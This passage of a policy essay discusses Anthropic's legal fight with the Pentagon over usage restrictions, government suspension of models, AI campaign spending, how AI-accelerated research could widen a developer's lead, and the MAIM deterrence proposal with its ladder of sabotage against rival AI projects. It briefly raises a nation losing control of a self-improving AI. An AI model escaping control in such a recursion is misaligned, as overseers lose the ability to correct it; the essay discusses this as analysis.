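Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws, but the courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

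A court victory for Anthropic might come too late to have much effect on the Pentagon's choice of supplier. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to its chief technology officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

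### What rivalry did

Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows why one company's refusal is a weak check. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon, the next best model is worth 90, and the disruption of switching takes away another 5. Anthropic's refusal would then leave the Pentagon 15 worse off. If all four contractors refused, it would lose nearly 100.

Competition between suppliers keeps an elected government from depending on one company, but it also means that a company with good reasons to refuse the government can't prevent much by doing so. A joint refusal by several companies would be far more effective. It could also look like an illegal boycott, and it would give a few unelected executives the veto that Thayer objected to.

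Many employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Nolan reports that nearly 900 employees of the two companies signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics resigned over the company's Pentagon agreement. They all acted as individuals, and neither OpenAI nor Google filed a brief of its own in the Washington case.

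Business groups had more practical reasons to help. TechNet and three other associations explained in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that many of their members build products with Claude and sell them to the government. They argued that if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security designation without following the required steps, the rules on government purchasing would protect no one.

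Microsoft, a military contractor and a partner of Anthropic, asked for a pause so that suppliers would not have to change their products immediately. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) report in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* that Microsoft preferred a negotiated settlement and cited OpenAI's agreement as a sign that one was possible.

The associations' reasoning resembles Stephenson's account of political parties that protect the courts because they may need them later. A company that gains a contract because the government has punished its competitor may be the next to refuse a government demand. Rivalry therefore both hurt and helped Anthropic, as OpenAI took the business while other companies in the industry defended the rule that Anthropic was relying on.

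The four conditions for a check held unevenly:

- **Detection** was the weakest. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it had no direct way of knowing whether the Pentagon was keeping to its terms. Even asking was risky. Press reports had the military using Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a question from Anthropic about how the Pentagon was using Claude reportedly helped start the quarrel.
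- **Motive** held for Anthropic, which gave up a large customer. It failed for the competitor that took the work, unless OpenAI's terms turn out to be as protective as Altman said.
- **Power** came mostly from the courts. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but only a judge could lift the wider penalties.
- **Lasting over time** is doubtful. The Pentagon has largely replaced Anthropic, and in June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's approval.

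Neither side in the dispute defended the interests of everyone it affected. A group of civil and digital rights organisations filed a brief supporting neither party, arguing that the military's use of Claude to select targets was already illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether each strike was lawful. Anthropic's two restrictions covered surveillance of Americans and weapons without a human operator, but not a foreign civilian harmed by a strike that an officer had approved in a hurry. Madison's system of checks has the same limitation, because it relies on officeholders to resist wrongs that encroach on their own offices.

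Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* concludes that the United States has no productive and predictable balance between AI companies and the state, and takes this dispute as proof. The courts restrained the government somewhat, but that depended on the company being able to afford two lawsuits at once, and a small supplier facing the same threat would probably have signed.

### When the government holds back a model

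In June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models. Constantin writes that no court had to rule first, and that developers in India who had built products on the models lost access overnight.

A government that can act this quickly has a power that rival companies lack, but the speed also makes that power easy to abuse. Officials might suspend a model because they have found a real danger or because they want to hurt a company that is suing them, and outsiders cannot tell which unless they learn the reasons. A court can correct a bad order only after the damage has begun. Foreign developers are in an even worse position because they cannot vote for the government that cuts them off.

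Test results will often be the reason for holding back a model. Federal testing of unreleased models began as a voluntary arrangement in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give a government institute access to major new models before release. Some results have to stay secret because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would also help anyone who read it.

Ball, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, has warned that classified testing could concentrate power in government. Officials who test a model in secret learn what it can do before Congress, the courts or the public do. If they can also delay its release, they could keep using it while everyone else waits, and no outsider could judge whether the delay was justified.

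Mythos shows how such an advantage could arise without anyone planning it. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model before releasing it outside the company, then gave government partners access. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it by April, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation of Anthropic as a risk. Early access had a good purpose, because Anthropic wanted help securing important software, but it also meant that an intelligence agency was using a model that most of the public could not.

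Even when test results are classified, others could still check them. A congressional committee could read the results, though one run by the president's own party may not question them closely. Private verifiers with security clearances could repeat some of the tests. Under either arrangement, the government could still stop a dangerous model, but it would have to explain its decision to someone it does not control.

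### Company money in the midterms

Companies can also try to influence the people who will write the rules. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

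Campaign spending can capture legislators without bribing them. A legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may quietly weaken a bill to avoid the same treatment. If spending $10 million against one candidate makes 50 other legislators more cautious, the cost is only $200,000 per legislator.

According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and the groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well, but AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results may therefore owe more to the Democrats' large victory than to either side's spending. Election results also would not show which legislators had already softened their positions.

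Because AI companies and their backers funded both sides, a candidate attacked by one group could hope for help from the other. This benefit of rivalry extends only to questions on which the companies disagree. When the leading developers asked for protection from antitrust law in September, none of them had a reason to fund a candidate who opposed that protection.

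## Whether a balance of power lasts when one side gains a large lead

A political candidate attacked by one AI company can turn to another for help only while both companies have money and influence. Competitors, regulators and foreign governments also lose the ability to restrain an actor that becomes much stronger than they are. In most industries a leader's advantage shrinks as others copy it, but this may not happen in AI, because a company can use its best AI to build a better one.

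### How a one-month lead grows

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in ability. Suppose developer A is one month ahead of developer B. Each uses only its own AI to speed up its research, so B goes through the same stages as A, one month later. A is then always ahead by whatever it achieved in the past month. The table measures that lead in months of progress at the original speed.

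| Speed of research | A's lead if each uses only its own AI | A's lead if both speed up at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 1 |
| Four times as fast | 4 | 1 |

After six doublings, A would be 64 units ahead, which is more than five years of progress at the original speed. But if both developers always speed up at the same time, perhaps because they use the same AI tools, A stays one unit ahead. At four times the original speed, B could make up that unit in about a week.

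Even when A is four units ahead, B reaches A's present level a month later. To stay ahead, A must either use that month to gain a lasting advantage, such as control of the chips B needs, or keep accelerating. If progress reaches a limit, B catches up. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the outcome depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it continues, and how much the leading project can do without outsiders.

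Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that a sudden leap is likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he predicts that AI will improve in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Scientists will still have to validate discoveries, and factories will still have to make products, so many advantages could take years to matter. He may be right about manufacturing, but an advantage in hacking wouldn't have to wait for factories to produce anything.

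### How large the gaps are now

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the first doubling may already have happened. Anthropic's lead may not have doubled, because its competitors may have sped up too. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But outsiders mostly compare released models, so a company that kept its best model to itself could be further ahead than it looked.

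In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney described China as only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. If each country relied on its own AI and research became four times as fast, a six-month gap would come to equal two years of progress at the old speed.

The difference in computing power is larger. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters and China had about 15%. Those shares are more than a year old, but China still relies heavily on Huawei, which makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

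So far, a large shortage of chips seems to have set China back only months. The shortage could set it back further once AI does the research, because the number of chips would then determine how many AI researchers a country can run. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could probably steal an American model, but it would still lack the chips to run as many copies as the United States.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

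A country that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the great powers can already stop each other, and that the threat could deter all of them from seeking dominance through AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect devastating retaliation.

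The main danger that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is fully automated recursive self-improvement, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The country running the project might gain weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, or it might lose control of its AI. Either outcome would threaten every other country, so rivals have a motive to intervene.

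Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Sabotage the project secretly, for example by corrupting its training or making its chips fail more often.
3. Openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Attack those sites physically.
5. Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

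They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

For this to work, rivals must be able to recognise a dangerous project in time and stop it without starting a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the largest data centres being easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities, and to accept inspections. AI systems acting as inspectors might report only whether a site complied, to protect its secrets.

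A recent attack confirms that data centres are vulnerable. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) calls the attack the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. But Iran was already at war, so the attack is weak evidence that a country at peace would take the same risk to stop an AI project.

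### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney object that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and no single step clearly justifies an attack. A developer might also hide its work or spread it over many sites. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that MAIM shares an assumption with Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a moratorium that countries would enforce with airstrikes if necessary. Both assume there is a level of progress that others can detect and interrupt before it is too late.

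*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a September reply to critics, proposed a fully automated research programme as the line that nobody may cross. One critic had warned that such a programme might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give rivals months or years to react. They also argued that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks they would answer with nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid.

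The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice if it failed, whereas research becomes automated gradually. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not measure the acceleration in research precisely, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that inspections could allow more precise limits, but the scheme then depends on rivals agreeing to inspections.

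A country might also see the danger and still do nothing. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would do enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't. The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite, are a better example of a government following through, but Iran couldn't respond with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could. An American policy document from 2018 said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

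Sabotage might also be too mild a punishment to deter a country from racing. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that a country which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose dominance is worth 100, giving up is worth nothing, and racing uses resources worth 10. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90%. If the country would also lose a share in the benefits of AI worth 40 by racing, a chance above 50% is enough to deter it. The threat of sabotage therefore works much better alongside an agreement that gives each side benefits it would lose by racing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for such agreements and think the threat of sabotage will push countries towards them.

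Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that a known ladder of responses makes mistakes less likely. Their reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the alternative is calm, but it is weaker against Mazarr, who expects slower progress and so sees less need for anyone to attack.

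Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each kept up in AI, gathered intelligence on the other and prepared its society for accidents and misuse. Each would also disperse, hide and harden its data centres so that an attack could not succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard hidden, hardened data centres as a sign that a country was preparing a bid for dominance. Mazarr's plan would also be difficult to carry out, because each country would have to monitor the other's progress while concealing part of its own AI system.

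### What happened to earlier balances

Many scholars of international relations expect states to resist a bid for dominance even without a doctrine that commits them to it. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, argued that when one state grows too strong, others copy its methods and form alliances against it. He drew his theory from European history, in which every attempt at lasting domination failed.

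Nine scholars examined whether the pattern holds elsewhere, in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). They looked mainly outside modern Europe, because European history can't provide an independent test of a theory that scholars built to explain it. Their cases included these:

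| States | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and its neighbours | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated the region, then collapsed |
| Persia and the Greek cities | 5th century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Rome and its Mediterranean rivals | From about 200 BC | Rome came to dominate them |
| The kingdoms and republics of India | 600–232 BC | One empire took over most of the subcontinent |
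| The warring states of China | To 221 BC | The state of Qin conquered all the others |
| China and its neighbours | AD 1300–1900 | China was the leading power for most of the period |

Kaufman and colleagues found that one state usually came to dominate in the cases they studied. Their book also draws on a larger survey of more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) reports that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common in that survey, and that Europe was exceptional in avoiding domination by one power. Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) and concluded that together they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that power is normally balanced.

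Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why resistance to a rising power can come too late. Resistance is a collective action problem, so states wait for others to fight, or join the stronger side for a share of the gains. They may not know which of several strong states is the greatest threat, and weakening one can make it easier for another to dominate. The rising power can buy off its opponents one at a time. Powerful groups at home may oppose a ruler who wants to copy the rising power's methods.

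They also expect a balance to break more easily when power is cumulative, meaning a conqueror can use what it has taken to take more. AI that improves AI would make power cumulative without conquest. Europe's balance survived partly because new powers, such as Russia and the United States, joined from the edges. New powers may find it harder to join in AI. Segal thinks that if AI can rapidly improve itself, middle powers such as India and Japan may never catch up.

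Ancient states didn't have nuclear weapons, however. A country with missile submarines can make conquest ruinous even for a much richer enemy, so a balance of power may be more likely to last now than it was in ancient times. That protection ends if AI helps one side find the submarines or intercept the missiles.

### When rulers can do without people

A lasting balance between states would not protect people from their own governments. Ball argues that AI could remove a restraint on rulers that is much older than any constitution. Governments have always needed soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to run their offices, and workers to tax, and all of these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

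Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, and AI could replace most officials. If data centres also produced most of a country's income, the government could fund itself from their output. If half of all workers stopped working in protest, a government that got 90% of its revenue from taxing work would lose 45% of its revenue, while one that got 10% that way would lose only 5%. Ball warns that elections might continue after people had lost any means of making a government respect the results.

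Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil and tax their people lightly, but they still need people to guard the oil and police the streets. Ball's argument is strongest when machines supply both the force and the money. Even then, rulers would depend on the engineers who maintain the machines and the companies that supply them, and either group could refuse to cooperate. But a few hundred engineers are easier to pay, threaten or replace than an army. Companies can be replaced too, as when the Pentagon turned to other suppliers after Anthropic refused its terms.

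### Who should hold a decisive lead

Forethought's note on world government considers what to do if one project pulls so far ahead that it can decide what happens to everyone else. If a private company runs the project, the company's government could take it over. If a government runs it, other countries could restrain the project by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips until they receive a copy of the AI.

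If such a project is likely, Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, because some members could object if another became authoritarian. The coalition would start with temporary rules and renegotiate them after a set number of years. Voting weights would stay fixed so that no country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty, giving them less reason to sabotage it.

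The coalition would face more checks from its own members but fewer from outsiders. If it included every country that makes an essential part of the chip supply chain, no outsider could withhold those parts from it.

### Selling every model a company uses

A government could instead try to stop a decisive lead from developing. Planned Obsolescence considers keeping several companies at the same level, but objects that this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe. The post suggests two other rules:

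- If a company uses a model internally, it must offer that model for sale to anyone.
- Companies must train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them otherwise.

An outside body would have to verify compliance with both. A model that obeyed the law might refuse to help a chief executive seize power, but it would be less useful against a government with enough votes to change the law, as Hungary's had.

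In the example of the two developers, the sales rule would let B use A's latest AI. Both could then speed up, and A's lead would stay at one unit instead of growing to four. But A could undermine the rule by charging more than anyone would pay, or by selling B access to a hundred copies while running a hundred thousand itself. The rule would need to limit the price and guarantee B a supply of computing power, and B would still need good researchers to make use of the AI.

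The conflict with safety is harder to fix. Under a strict sales rule, Anthropic could not have given early access to Mythos only to partners who were helping to secure important software. It would have had to either stop using the model itself or also offer it to people who wanted to break into that software.

Testing a model before sale would help, but it takes time. If A may use a new model during a month of tests while B has to wait, B will have built one at least as good by the time it receives A's. A, working at four times the original speed, will be four units ahead again, so the rule will not have reduced its lead.

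A government could close that gap by forbidding A to use the model for its own research until the tests are over. Both developers could then start using it for research on the same day, and A would have a strong reason to make it safe quickly. But a foreign developer not bound by the law could use the month to catch up or pull ahead. An overseer would also need access to A's computers, to check that staff who said they were testing the model weren't using it to build the next one.
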